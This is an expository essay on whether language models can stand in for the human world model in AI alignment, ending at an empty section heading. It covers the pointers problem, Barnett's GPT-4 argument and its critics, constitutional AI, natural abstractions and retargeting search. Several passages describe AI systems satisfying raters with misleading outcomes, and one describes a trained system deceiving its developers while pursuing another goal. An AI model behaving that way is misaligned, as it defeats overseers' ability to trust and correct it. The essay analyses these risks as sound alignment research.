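# Large language models as proxies for the human world model

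## What a stand-in for the human world model would have to do

A world model is the internal picture of how things are and how they work that a person or machine uses to predict events and make decisions. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, mostly from human writing. Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people want, think such a network could act as a proxy for the human world model. A machine could then use a language model to determine what people mean by words like "happy", "fair" or "healthy", without anyone having to define them by hand.

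The proposal responds to a difficulty that has little to do with language. What people care about is surprisingly hard to convey to a machine, because they care about things as they picture them, and most of those things can't be observed directly. For example, a mother wants her son to be content. She doesn't particularly want a certain pattern of activity in his neurons, and she wouldn't settle for a cheerful voice on the phone, though that may be her only evidence. His contentment is a latent variable in her world model, which means she has to infer it.

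### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, worked the difficulty out for an idealised person. This person has a causal model of the world (a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects) and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Write M for the person's model, Z for the latent variables in it, x for what the person has observed, and U(Z) for how much the person values each state of Z. The person ranks each possible action a by

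E_M[ U(Z) | x, a ]

which is the average of U(Z), weighted by how probable M makes each state of Z given the observations and the action.

The input to U is Z, and x only helps the person guess Z. They may never learn whether the guess is right. In Wentworth's example, a person can hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. A person can even value the happiness of strangers they have never thought about, because choosing between actions only requires knowing how U would change, and few actions affect those strangers.

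The most serious difficulty is that Z belongs to M, the person's model. The machine has a different model, N, with its own variables W, and W may contain nothing that matches Z. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do, and to explain what "correspond" means. The machine needs a translation f such that f(W) represents in N what Z represents in M. It could then rank actions by E_N[ U(f(W)) | a ], using its own, better predictions to pursue the person's values. Without f, it can either adopt M, including every mistake in M, or keep N and have no input for U. Wentworth likens learning values in the second case to learning to imitate a text-search program without any access to text.

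Asking a person which worlds they prefer can teach an AI system the wrong values. Suppose the system shows someone snapshots of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Two of the worlds are similar, except that one has a genocide going on in a country that seldom makes the news. Their snapshots look much the same, so the person ranks them about equally. A few snapshots of other worlds show mass graves, probably in pictures of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. From these rankings the system may well learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It could have pointed out the hidden killings, but only if it already treated them as important, which is what the rankings were meant to teach it.

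Ranking the system's proposed actions directly, without snapshots, has other problems. People cannot compute all the consequences of an action, and their models may predict the consequences wrongly. Their models may also not include the action, just as a premodern farmer's would not have included genetic engineering.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the gap exact. A woman owns a degraded woodland and wants it healthy again. Let U be 1 if the woodland is healthy in five years and 0 otherwise. A machine offers her two plans and shows her photographs of how each would turn out. Plan A restores the woodland and has an 80% chance of success, but a recovering woodland is full of gaps and dead trunks, so the photographs leave her only 70% confident that it is healthy. Plan B installs very realistic artificial trees.

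| | Chance that the woodland is healthy | Owner's confidence from the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: restoration | 80% | 70% |
| Plan B: artificial trees | 0% | 95% |

Plan B wins by 25 points on her ratings, but plan A wins by 80 on what she values. Her ratings are careful and consistent, since 95% is a sensible thing to believe from the photographs alone. A machine that learned to predict her ratings perfectly would choose plan B, and a thousand more ratings of the same kind would only make it more confident in that choice. Walking through the wood would reveal the trick in this case, but people can't directly check many of the things they care about.

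The 80% figure also assumes that somebody has already defined a healthy woodland in terms of the machine's variables. Those might include soil moisture, beetle counts and tonnes of stored carbon, with no single variable for health. If we translate health as stored carbon, a dense plantation of one fast-growing species may come out healthier than an ancient wood. Wentworth concedes that his snapshots raise the same problem, because anyone who complains that the system serves a person's estimate and neglects the real value is assuming that the real value has a meaning outside the person's head.

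Some human concepts correspond to nothing in reality. A person may want the ghosts of their ancestors to actually be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a helpful machine should do. The concept of a tree is at the other extreme, since even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree is informative about the next. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that concepts like this "bind to" reality, meaning that they let whoever holds them make sound predictions about new cases. The essay also complains that theorists who study such concepts mathematically keep returning to dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and very rarely take up friendship, loyalty or goodness. The criticism is fair, and it bears on any hope that different learners will converge on the same "natural" abstractions, because much of what people value is more like friendship than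 like trees.

### Why behaviour is not enough

If asking fails, a machine might try to infer people's values from what they do. But a person's behaviour depends only on their estimate of Z, so it carries no information about where that estimate is wrong. It also reveals nothing about outcomes the person's choices cannot affect, such as the happiness of people they will never meet. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes this problem using a set V of all a person's values, each one an outcome paired with how much the person cares about it. The values the person communicates, S, are only a subset of V, and the machine has to infer the rest. This is hard because human values depend heavily on context and do not seem to reduce to a few principles from which the machine could derive the missing ones.

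Inferring a person's values is harder when the observer and the person use different concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analysed this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from their actions. They show that a learner that neglects the person's concepts can get the person's values systematically wrong. For example, young children often judge that a taller glass holds more, however narrow it is, so a child who wants more juice may reach for a tall thin glass that holds less. An observer who assumes that she measures volume as adults do will conclude that she wants less juice or likes tall glasses. Rane and colleagues propose inferring concepts and values together. Human participants in their experiments did something similar, reasoning about which concepts an agent was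 using when it acted.

*Concept Alignment*, a 2024 essay, also mentions children's ideas about liquids as a case where even humans differ in their concepts. Its larger argument is that people can negotiate over values only because they already conceive of the world in much the same way, so work on shared concepts should come before work on shared values. Language models are interesting because they might supply those shared concepts without extra work.

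### Why human writing looked like a way in

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pre-training they run a neural network over a very large body of text, most of it human writing, which they have cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and adjusts the network's parameters, often many billions of numbers, so that the right token would have received a little more. The quantity it drives down is the average of

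−log p(next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a token to which the network gave a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a token at 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. A network trained this way can continue almost any text plausibly. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and rewards for completing tasks. (The ratings are open to the same objection as the woodland owner's.)

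Pre-training makes no mention of happiness or health, but it rewards anything inside the network that functions like those concepts, because it helps the network predict text. Suppose a letter begins, "He told me he was fine, though he has stopped answering the phone and the garden has gone to seed." A network that keeps track of how the man really is, as well as what he told the writer, will predict the rest of the letter better than one that does not. Human writing is full of such passages, because people write about what they care about and in the terms in which they care about it. How far trained networks actually contain anything that functions like these concepts is an empirical question.

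A commenter on *a case for ai alignment being difficult* argued that when people can specify something only loosely, the best way to get a pointer to it is often to have a system learn another task that necessarily includes it, and then specialise. The same approach should apply to values. Text prediction is a natural candidate for the other task, and unlike a better model of physics, it covers things that do not exist. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* observes that anyone trying to predict the text of the Harry Potter books will do badly without at least an implicit concept of Harry Potter. Similarly, a language model can have a usable concept of an ancestor's ghost because people have written so much about ghosts. That concept is a good guide to what a believer means, but it does not determine what the model should do for the believer.

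Wentworth allowed one major exception to the pointers problem: an AI system that purely imitates people. Language models come close to this. An imitator does not need to translate between its variables and theirs, and its faults are mostly those of the people it copies. The exception no longer applies once someone uses the imitator to steer a more capable system, because that system has to extract an answer from it. One can ask the language model in plain words or look for the concept in the network's internal activity. Either way, the specialising step in the commenter's recipe is still needed, and it requires its own signal to show when it has succeeded.

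### Three jobs for a proxy

A language model could stand in for the human world model as a predictor, a source of concepts or a target. These roles differ greatly in difficulty, and success in one does not show that a model can fill the next.

**Predicting what people say and choose** is the easiest job to check, because researchers can compare the model's predictions with real answers. It is also useful in its own right, for instance for piloting a survey. In the woodland case, a perfect predictor would output 70% for restoration and 95% for artificial trees, so anyone who used those outputs to choose a plan would choose the artificial trees.

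**Containing the concepts people think with.** Here the model must contain something that varies with the health of the woodland and not with how well it photographs. It should read zero for the artificial trees even when the model correctly predicts the owner's enthusiasm for them. Correct answers to test questions are weak evidence that a model has such a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benchmarks for language models are often exams written for people, and argues that such an exam is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Forty questions can test a person's understanding of a whole subject because human errors follow familiar patterns and the examiner chooses questions that catch them. A model with different patterns of error could answer all forty correctly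 without having the concepts they test, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

There is no settled view of what would count as better evidence. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint, notes that people have asked the same question about animals and infants, who can't give fluent answers that might mislead us. Even if a network contains the right concept, someone still has to find it and interpret it correctly before it is useful.

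When a proxy serves as the target that another system optimises, that system searches through possible plans and keeps those the proxy scores highest. The proxy then has to be right about the plans the search finds, which may resemble nothing anyone has written about or rated. The search also tends to select plans that the proxy mistakenly scores too high. A network might correctly sort every wood in a forestry textbook by how healthy it is, yet give its highest score to a strange arrangement of irrigated moss. Such an error may never matter while machines can carry out only ordinary plans. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that if AI systems become better than people at bringing about outcomes, it becomes more pressing that they predict human values correctly even for far-fetched catastrophes.

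## The view that a language model can simply be asked

The most direct way to use a language model as a proxy is to ask it a question in plain words. The woodland owner's machine could describe the outcome of each plan to a language model, ask whether the woodland described is healthy, and choose a plan based on the answers. People who favour this approach think that alignment researchers spent years on a problem that text prediction has since largely solved.

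### Ngo and Wentworth on what counts as a pointer

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested an early version of this idea to Wentworth in the comments on *The Pointers Problem*. He expected an advanced AI system to understand very well what he meant by his English words, and even what a more intelligent version of himself with more coherent concepts would want them to refer to. If so, a person could find the machine's counterpart to one of their latent variables by describing it in English, and Ngo was unsure what remained of the problem.

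Wentworth replied that the system also has to do what the person means. Suppose developers train an AI system to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person offers to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may understand the request perfectly, but a design with dangerous side effects earns the same press as a safe one if the person notices the side effects only after pressing the button.

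Ngo thought this was a different problem. *The Pointers Problem* had defined its subject as finding which variables correspond to a person's, and the button example assumes that the system has already found them. He suggested the name "motivation problem" for the remaining question of how to make a system care about a given function of the variables in its own world model. For example, a person and an alien could discuss happiness until they agreed on exactly what the word covers, and the alien might still not care whether any human is happy. That seems a very different problem from a child's belief in ghosts.

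Wentworth answered that a matching variable can exist inside a system without being useful. The people building the system can't create a training signal that refers to the variable until they know which one it is or have some other way to pick it out. Another participant doubted that the variables would match at all. An AI system might have a very efficient model of fusion generators that leaves out the safety precautions most people take for granted when they ask for one. Similarly, physicists of different periods have used the word "gravity" for rather different things.

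Ngo also worried that Wentworth was using the word "pointer" too broadly. He imagined four aliens. One obeys any command it understands, another learns from rewards, a third would need brain surgery to acquire human values, and the last would change only after millennia of selective breeding. If a pointer must be enough to get an alien to do what we mean, a sentence is a pointer for the first alien, but the last requires a breeding programme. Wentworth held that every case includes the same task of making sure that the sentence, rewards, surgery or breeding select what the person wants and nothing else. He then restated the pointers problem as specifying what someone means well enough to be usable, assuming that other work will get the AI to follow the specification.

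Given that restatement, the two agreed more than they seemed to. They still disagreed about whether an English sentence, as a capable system interprets it, is a good enough specification, and in 2020 there was little to test this on.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the leading writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long warned that alignment would be extremely hard. In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, gave MIRI reason to consider one part of alignment easier than it had before.

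His first premise is that MIRI's writers had treated value identification as hard, meaning that it is hard to obtain a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones accurately enough for a machine to maximise it. In a fable by Yudkowsky, you wish for your mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the device that grants the wish throws her out. In 2017 Soares used the example of the broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. A year earlier he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

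Barnett then claimed that GPT-4 distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, at least when someone describes the outcomes in text. It also generally does what people intend, even if their words are loose. (How well such judgments match people's own is an empirical matter with its own literature.)

The argument depends most on its next premise, that GPT-4 gives its judgments openly when asked. A system could understand human values very well and still lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use its knowledge as a function. Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of people, but he claimed that GPT-4 supplied something more, an understanding that its users could consult.

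Barnett's last premise is that a value function is adequate if it is about as good as a human's judgment. He argued that Yudkowsky's fable used the same standard, because it concerned all the judgments "you would make" about your mother's rescue, and those judgments are already in your brain. On this argument, people will soon be able to ask a successor to GPT-4 that also handles images whether an outcome is good or bad, and use its answer as a human value function. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer.

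The notation from Wentworth's problem makes it easier to see what this would achieve. There the machine had its own variables W but lacked the translation f and the utility function U. Let d(W) be a description of an outcome in words or pictures, and let q(d) be the probability that the language model gives to the answer "good" when someone shows it the description d. The machine can then rank its actions by

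E_N[ q(d(W)) | a ]

where q does the work of U and f together. This is a real saving, because no one has to write down either of them. The machine does still have to turn its variables into a description, and the description may leave out what matters. If d mentions that the trees are artificial, a good language model will give plan B a very low score. If d contains only the photographs, a reasonable score for plan B is about 95%, the same as the owner's. The unreported genocide could return in the same way. So a model that answers well removes the need to define health, but someone must still ensure that the descriptions are complete, and an average person's judgment is no help with facts that the person never hears.

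A commenter pressed Barnett on how he would build something with this. They outlined a strategy of asking a model whether each outcome is good or bad, using the answers as a reward model (a model that scores another system's behaviour during training), and training a capable agent on the scores. Barnett thought this general strategy had a more than 50% chance of working to his satisfaction. He assumed that someone would separately find a way to make the agent's learned objectives hold up in new situations, and he expected further work on supervising systems more capable than people and on errors that extreme optimisation might expose. The commenter objected that an agent whose objectives remain right in every new situation sounds like nearly the whole of alignment. That seems correct, so even if every premise of Barnett's argument is true, it shows only that one component of alignment has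 become easier.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason why asking a language model might succeed where programming did not. Someone buying a product may consider its price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, how much they want to support the seller, and any number of other things. Even if we stopped at 24 criteria, we could not say how much each one weighs or whether they add up. Most of our values are also implicit, so we use them without being able to state them. A language model learns values, together with knowledge, from patterns in human text, so nobody has to state them. Heylighen thinks this is also how the models concentrate on what is relevant.

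Heylighen concludes that a mathematically complete utility function is impossible, because when many variables interact, the number of possible outcomes grows so fast that no physical computer could evaluate them all. On this view, it makes sense to ask a model about the choice at hand, but its answers will never cover the value of every possible outcome. Barnett's plan probably still works, since a planner only needs to compare the options it has found.

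### Choosing goals from what a system has already learned

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, turned the same hope into a general method, which he called goal selection from learned knowledge. Developers usually try to create the right goals through reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat behavior that was rewarded. Herd proposes that they first let a system learn about the world by whatever method works best. They would then pause its training, choose a concept it has already learned, and make that concept its goal.

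He compares this to explaining kindness to an alien. You could show it many scenes of people helping one another, but it might conclude that you meant something similar, such as charity with a hint of condescension. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of kindness and say "that!". If it knew some English, you could use the word and then add more words as needed. Learning from rewards is like learning from the scenes, because the learner has to guess what the examples have in common.

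Training on prediction should produce better concepts than training on reward, because a prediction error carries detailed information about what happened, while a reward is a single number that measures how well things went. The simplest application is to language model agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan and carry out tasks. Their developers can state the goal in a sentence. Other versions of the method select a concept directly from a network's internal activity.

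Herd acknowledges that developers may choose the wrong concept, and that a concept that fits present circumstances may fail in very different ones. The concept's meaning inside the system can also shift if any part of the network keeps learning. For these reasons, he would not trust current models with "human flourishing" as a goal in every context. He thinks they adequately understand more modest instructions, such as ensuring that a particular team can shut them down for adjustments, and he prefers goals of the form "do what I mean, and check with me".

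Yudkowsky also wants modest goals of this kind, but he doubts that language models can supply them. He argues that concepts such as corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) are not part of ordinary life, and that the training text doesn't contain them as values because people don't have those values. The reply was that people still write about these concepts, and that corrigibility mostly elaborates on the ordinary idea of continuing to do what certain people say. The reply seems right, at least about what the word means.

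### Language models as judges under written principles

Developers already ask language models for value judgments on a large scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the best-known method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The company wrote a list of principles in ordinary English, its "constitution", and used a language model to apply them in two stages of training.

In the opening stage the model answers a provocative request, criticises its own answer in light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the later stage it produces pairs of answers to the same request, and a language model acting as judge reads a principle and says which answer fits it better. The developers use the judge's probabilities as labels. If the judge gives 0.6 to "A" and 0.2 to "B", for instance, the label says that A is better with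 probability

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75

They train a reward model to reproduce such labels. It gives each answer a score r, and treats the probability that A is better as

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

so a label of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 points for A. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards answers with high scores. In the original version the judge replaced human raters only on harmlessness, and people still rated how helpful the answers were.

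In 2025 Anthropic applied the approach to filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It wrote down which kinds of content were and weren't allowed, had language models generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Its models use this document to write training examples and rank possible answers. This relies more on a model's grasp of human concepts than the list did, because applying a reason to a new case takes more interpretation than matching an answer to a rule.

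Herd counts constitutional AI as only a partial example of his method. The developers choose criteria in words the model already understands, but they still instil them through reinforcement learning, with the usual risk that the model learns something slightly different. The judge also has an easier task than the value function in Barnett's plan. It compares two pieces of text that it can read in full, whereas the value function must assess outcomes in the world. The everyday use of such judges is good evidence that models can apply a written principle to an ordinary answer, but much weaker evidence that their scores stay accurate when a system searches hard for answers that score well.

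### Predicting preferences and having them

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that GPT-4 was progress on the wrong problem. He said he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) to predict what people approve of. He considers it theoretically straightforward to get something into a system's predictions, but not into its preferences. On this view, the complexity of human wishes matters because it complicates what the system must be made to prefer. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings would be part of such a machine, but they were never the obstacle to building one.

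MIRI had earlier illustrated the difference with an example from evolution. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't make them abhor contraceptives. Another argument is that preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs, because a system with false beliefs makes false predictions, which training can correct, while nothing automatically corrects a system with accurate beliefs and bad aims. This asymmetry is weaker for systems that developers train on behaviour, since raters and judges can penalise bad aims whenever they show.

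Barnett objected that this reply addressed an argument he had not made. He had said explicitly that MIRI expected AI to understand people, and that a system which understands values might not pursue them. He argued that MIRI had described two hard tasks, writing down a good value function and getting a system to maximise it, and that the first now looked much easier. Soares's 2017 talk supports him, because it presented the choice of objective and the machinery that pursues it as separate parts and treated both as work to be done. Yudkowsky's side is right that progress on the first task does not address the second.

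Some participants questioned the distinction between predicting human preferences and having them. One asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts them, and what observation would show the difference. The distinction is not sharp in current practice, because developers often build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding a layer that outputs a single score. The system's standard of good behaviour therefore starts out with everything the language model has learned.

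A sceptic objected that when a user asks how to make a dangerous chemical, the model's reply will probably begin with "Sorry" or "Here", and that word mostly settles what follows. Whatever serves as the model's preference must therefore act within the computation for a single token, which leaves little room to weigh motives and consequences as a person would. The argument is weaker for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, as many now do.

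Another critic of Barnett was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but questioned whether powerful ones would care robustly. They would need to have no competing aims, generalise correctly and hold up under much stronger optimisation. He said he would change his mind if a model resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it not to do) without extra filters on its inputs or outputs. This is a more useful way to frame the dispute because people can already test for jailbreaks, but not for caring.

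Heylighen takes nearly the opposite position to Yudkowsky. He argues that living things have values because natural selection has given them a drive to stay alive. Language models have no such drive and take their goals from users' prompts, so he sees the real challenge as getting them to intelligently apply the ethical values they have learned. If he is right, the motivation problem is much smaller for systems that only answer questions. It is less clear that it is smaller for agents, because a goal from a carelessly written prompt can still do damage, and reinforcement learning may instil tendencies that no prompt mentions.

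### The telephone objection

One participant tried to state the remaining disagreement in terms of information. Human values are complex, so a system is very unlikely to acquire them by chance. But once GPT-4 exists, a very short piece of code can refer to them by calling GPT and asking it what's good.

A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short specification. Strangers and moral philosophers have human values, but nobody thinks being able to phone them solved any part of alignment. Optimists therefore need to explain what a language model makes possible that a phone call does not.

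Defenders of this view have answered the comparison to a stranger on the phone. A stranger would know almost nothing about the decision, couldn't take in all the relevant context, and would be far too slow to consult about every step of a plan. They would also be less intelligent than the system they were supposed to guide. A language model inside the system can share the system's information and reasoning and answer at the same speed. One defender compared it to a person as clever as you are, plugged directly into your brain and reusing your own world model. This answer succeeds against the comparison as stated, but it depends on a close integration that a separate model, called through a text interface, only partly provides.

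A more technical reply is that values have become easy to point to, but that this doesn't help. Suppose that, among the goals that earn high reward, training tends to produce the one with the shortest description in terms of the system's world model. As the world model improves, all descriptions get shorter, including those of goals we don't want. Say that human values take 1,000 bits to describe with a poor world model and a rival goal takes 990. With a better world model, the figures might be 30 and 20. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, the rival is favoured by 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1, in both cases.

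The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that training selects goals in quite this way. The argument also applies only to goals that emerge from training. If programmers write the call to the language model into the system's planning procedure, they have chosen the goal themselves, and the worry then applies to whichever parts of the system are still learned.

### Two meanings of "human values"

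Another participant, after reading the whole dispute, concluded that the parties meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations, while MIRI meant what people would endorse after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky calls the latter coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were.

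The gap can be very large. A language model trained on everything people had written by 1700, if asked whether slavery was acceptable, might accurately report that many respectable people thought so. That answer would be good in Barnett's sense but terrible in MIRI's. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that examples labelled by people can't fully convey what "good" means, because the future will contain borderline cases that nobody has imagined and that we would have to settle through real moral argument. The participant who drew the distinction guessed that this kind of moral progress is about as hard as making new scientific discoveries, and well beyond GPT-4. He also wasn't sure that the idea of ideal reflection is coherent.

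The same division applies to beliefs. Abram Demski, who had written about pointers before Wentworth, argued that an AI system should rely on the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, as well as on human values, because otherwise it may make plans that people have no reason to trust. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and they have ways of revising their concepts when that happens. Demski wants AI systems to learn which of those revisions people endorse, which would give the systems some guidance on how to help a person who cares about ghosts.

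Barnett accepted the distinction but denied that it defeats his argument. Yudkowsky himself had advised building AI systems for limited tasks before building any that act on humanity's behalf in general. A system that cures cancer needs to know that it mustn't kill the patients or cause other serious side effects, which takes ordinary judgment more than a finished moral philosophy. MIRI's writers had considered even this judgment very hard to convey. Barnett has the stronger case on this narrower point, because language models have made ordinary judgment about side effects easy to obtain.

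Soares replied that the hard part had always been singling out concepts that remain worth pursuing when a superintelligence optimises for them, not answering common-sense questions such as whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He doesn't think ordinary people can single out such concepts directly either. His best guess is that we should do it indirectly, by having the system work out what careful people would conclude. He said that learning values isn't all that hard if this approach works, and he estimated that choosing what to optimise is under a fifth of the alignment problem.

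But Soares would want the system to refer to actual people, not a language model's picture of them, because small flaws in how the model imitates human reflection could compound. If each step of an imagined process of reflection had a 99% chance of matching what people would have concluded, and no one corrected the errors, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error would be about 37%. Herd's advice to "check with me" addresses the assumption that no one corrects the errors, since people who review the conclusions along the way can catch some mistakes before the next step builds on them.

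## The view that human concepts can be found inside the network

A language model's answer conveys only what the model puts into words, so some researchers hope to use the concepts inside the network directly. If a network has a concept of health or fairness, the concept should exist as a pattern of activity among its artificial neurons, and an engineer who found the pattern could connect it to the part of an AI system that chooses plans. Wentworth made the main argument for this approach in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He asked whether AI systems might end up pursuing human values even if developers just kept making networks bigger and using whatever seemed to work. He thought this was plausible but unlikely, with a probability of about 10%.

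### From a perfect simulation to a simple pattern

A computer that simulated every molecule in a group of people could predict anything they would do, so their values would have to be somewhere in the simulation, as they are in the people. But the simulation would consist of the positions and velocities of molecules, none of which is labeled "what Alice wants". Anyone who wanted a machine to pursue Alice's values would still need a rule, which Wentworth calls the embedding of her values, for identifying them from the molecules. He concludes that predictive power alone does not define human values, because a model can contain them without giving anyone a way to identify them.

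The same is true of trees. A molecular simulation of a forest contains every tree, but no rule for which molecules belong to one. Yet many neural networks that engineers trained only for prediction do mark trees in a simple way. Sometimes a single neuron becomes active when a tree is present. In other cases the marker is a direction, meaning a fixed set of weights v such that the weighted sum

v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + ... + v_d h_d

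is high for trees and low for other things, where h is the list of activity levels in one layer of the network. A rule of this kind is extremely short compared with a rule for sorting molecules. Since it turns up in networks with different designs and training data, Wentworth looked for the explanation in the trees.

### Natural abstractions

His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Most facts about a tree make no difference to anything far away. The exact position of a molecule in a leaf affects the air around it, but the random motion of other air molecules drowns out the effect long before it reaches someone on the next hill. At that distance, what still matters is the tree's size, its species, whether it is in leaf, and so on. An abstraction summarises the information that survives. If X is every detail of the tree, Y is something far away, and F(X) is the summary, then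 F does its job when

P( Y | F(X) ) ≈ P( Y | X )

so that the summary predicts Y about as well as a complete list of molecules would. The abstraction is natural if much the same summary works for many different choices of Y.

The molecular simulation needs no summaries because it tracks everything. A network of limited size cannot do that, so it will predict better if it computes the summary and discards the rest. Different networks should then compute similar summaries, provided their data contain the thing being summarised. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they will soon recognise it as a distinct kind of thing once they see it. Wentworth expects people could learn most of an AI system's unfamiliar concepts in the same way, at least until systems can handle abstractions too large for a human brain.

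Wentworth argues that human values can be part of a natural abstraction even though they are a jumble of tendencies that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Trees are also messy products of evolution, he says, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He expects "human" to be one too, and expects it to include information about values, just as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

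He later corrected the usual reading of the 70% figure. It was for the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, together with the general hypothesis behind it, and he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was less certain about values themselves, mainly because they can differ so widely between distant cultures. For example, two cultures may disagree about how much liberty to give up for order, but they could hardly argue about it without a shared concept of liberty. This correction weakens the conclusion considerably. In the notation of the pointers problem, natural abstractions might supply the translation f, which maps liberty or health to the machine's variables, but U, which assigns a value to each, would have to be settled in some other way.

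Readers of the essay also raised doubts about f. One agreed that brains and networks both learn "tree" and that neither learns a concept covering only heads and thumbs, but he thought this depended partly on shared assumptions, such as that patterns recur and tend to be compact in space and time. Another predicted that the "tree" neurons in two networks trained on different data would often respond differently to logs, saplings, petrified trunks and sparkly plastic Christmas trees. A planner that searches widely is likely to come across cases like these, including the woodland owner's artificial trees.

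Someone also suggested a quick test for natural abstractions: whether people can usually tell what you mean from a few examples, without a definition. Human values seem to pass, while evolutionary fitness may not, since people often get it wrong until they see the formal definition. But some impossible things also pass. People readily grasp the idea of a voting rule that meets every reasonable standard of fairness, although Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of a standard list of requirements.

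### Reusing the concept in a second round of training

Even if a network contains the right concept, developers still have to get a system to act on it. Wentworth's suggestion relies on transfer learning, in which one learner builds on what another has learned. Developers first train a network to predict, then train a second learner on data about what people want, such as ratings, and let it use the first network's internal activity. The ratings are only a proxy for people's values, but if the first network has a simple embedding of those values, the second learner can easily score well by reusing it. The system would then be using a model of human values as a proxy for the ratings, which reverses the usual problem.

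This only works if the data are good enough to suggest human values but too noisy to reveal how people produced the data. Suppose the woodland owner rates plans by how healthy the woodland looks in photographs, and this differs from how healthy it is in 2% of cases (an invented figure). With 100 ratings, a learner that models the photographs predicts about two more ratings correctly than one that reuses the concept of health, which may not justify the extra complexity. With 10,000 ratings, it predicts about 200 more correctly, and training will probably find the difference. But if the photographs are so blurred that she rates every green picture highly, "green" will fit her ratings as well as "healthy" does.

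Wentworth admits that there may be no amount of noise that satisfies both conditions. Developers who build reward models from pretrained language models already do something similar, but they also try to collect many careful ratings, which makes the raters' habits easier to learn. The range between too little information and too much is even narrower if the first network already models people's opinions about values, as critics of this view argue.

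Wentworth put the chance of success at 10 to 20%, given a simple embedding. Multiplying by his 70% chance of such an embedding gives 7 to 14%, in line with his overall figure of about 10%. He thought most of the objectives developers might choose would fail, but that developers could try several and keep the systems that seemed to behave well. He most expected this process to fail by selecting systems for looking as if they worked. Such a system might not deceive anyone on purpose, but one commenter feared that it would, because a system that learns about its developers' goal before acquiring any goal of its own could use that knowledge to score well while pursuing something else.

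Wentworth roughly halved his estimate for the long run because people would have to rely on the first system to design safe successors, without any sure way to tell whether it was safe. He still considered success by this route unusually valuable, because a system with a basically correct model of human values could design a successor without magnifying earlier errors. A system that had learned to look good might instead design a successor that was even better at looking good.

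### Retargeting the search

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network is computing from its internal activity. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth argues that good enough interpretability tools would remove the need for the elaborate alignment schemes that people often hope to improve with them. Suppose a system chooses its actions using a part that takes a goal and searches for plans to achieve it. Suppose the system also has a concept of what its user intends. Engineers could then find where the search stores its goal and write that concept there. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search". It resembles Herd's proposal to choose goals from what a system has learned, but depends more on the system having a particular internal design.

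A critic doubted that capable systems have this design. A computer that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of the work is generating those candidates. If earlier training determined which plans the system generates, changing the goal used to choose among them may have little effect. For example, a forestry system that generates only plantation schemes will not restore an ancient wood, even if that is the goal it is given.

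The critic also preferred schemes that benefit from partial success in interpretability. In debate, a proposed method where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, one system could point out signs that its opponent is thinking about making a pathogen, even if nobody understood the rest of the opponent's network. Retargeting needs the whole concept and the right place to put it. This seems a serious practical disadvantage of retargeting, but it isn't a reason not to look for the concept.

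### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

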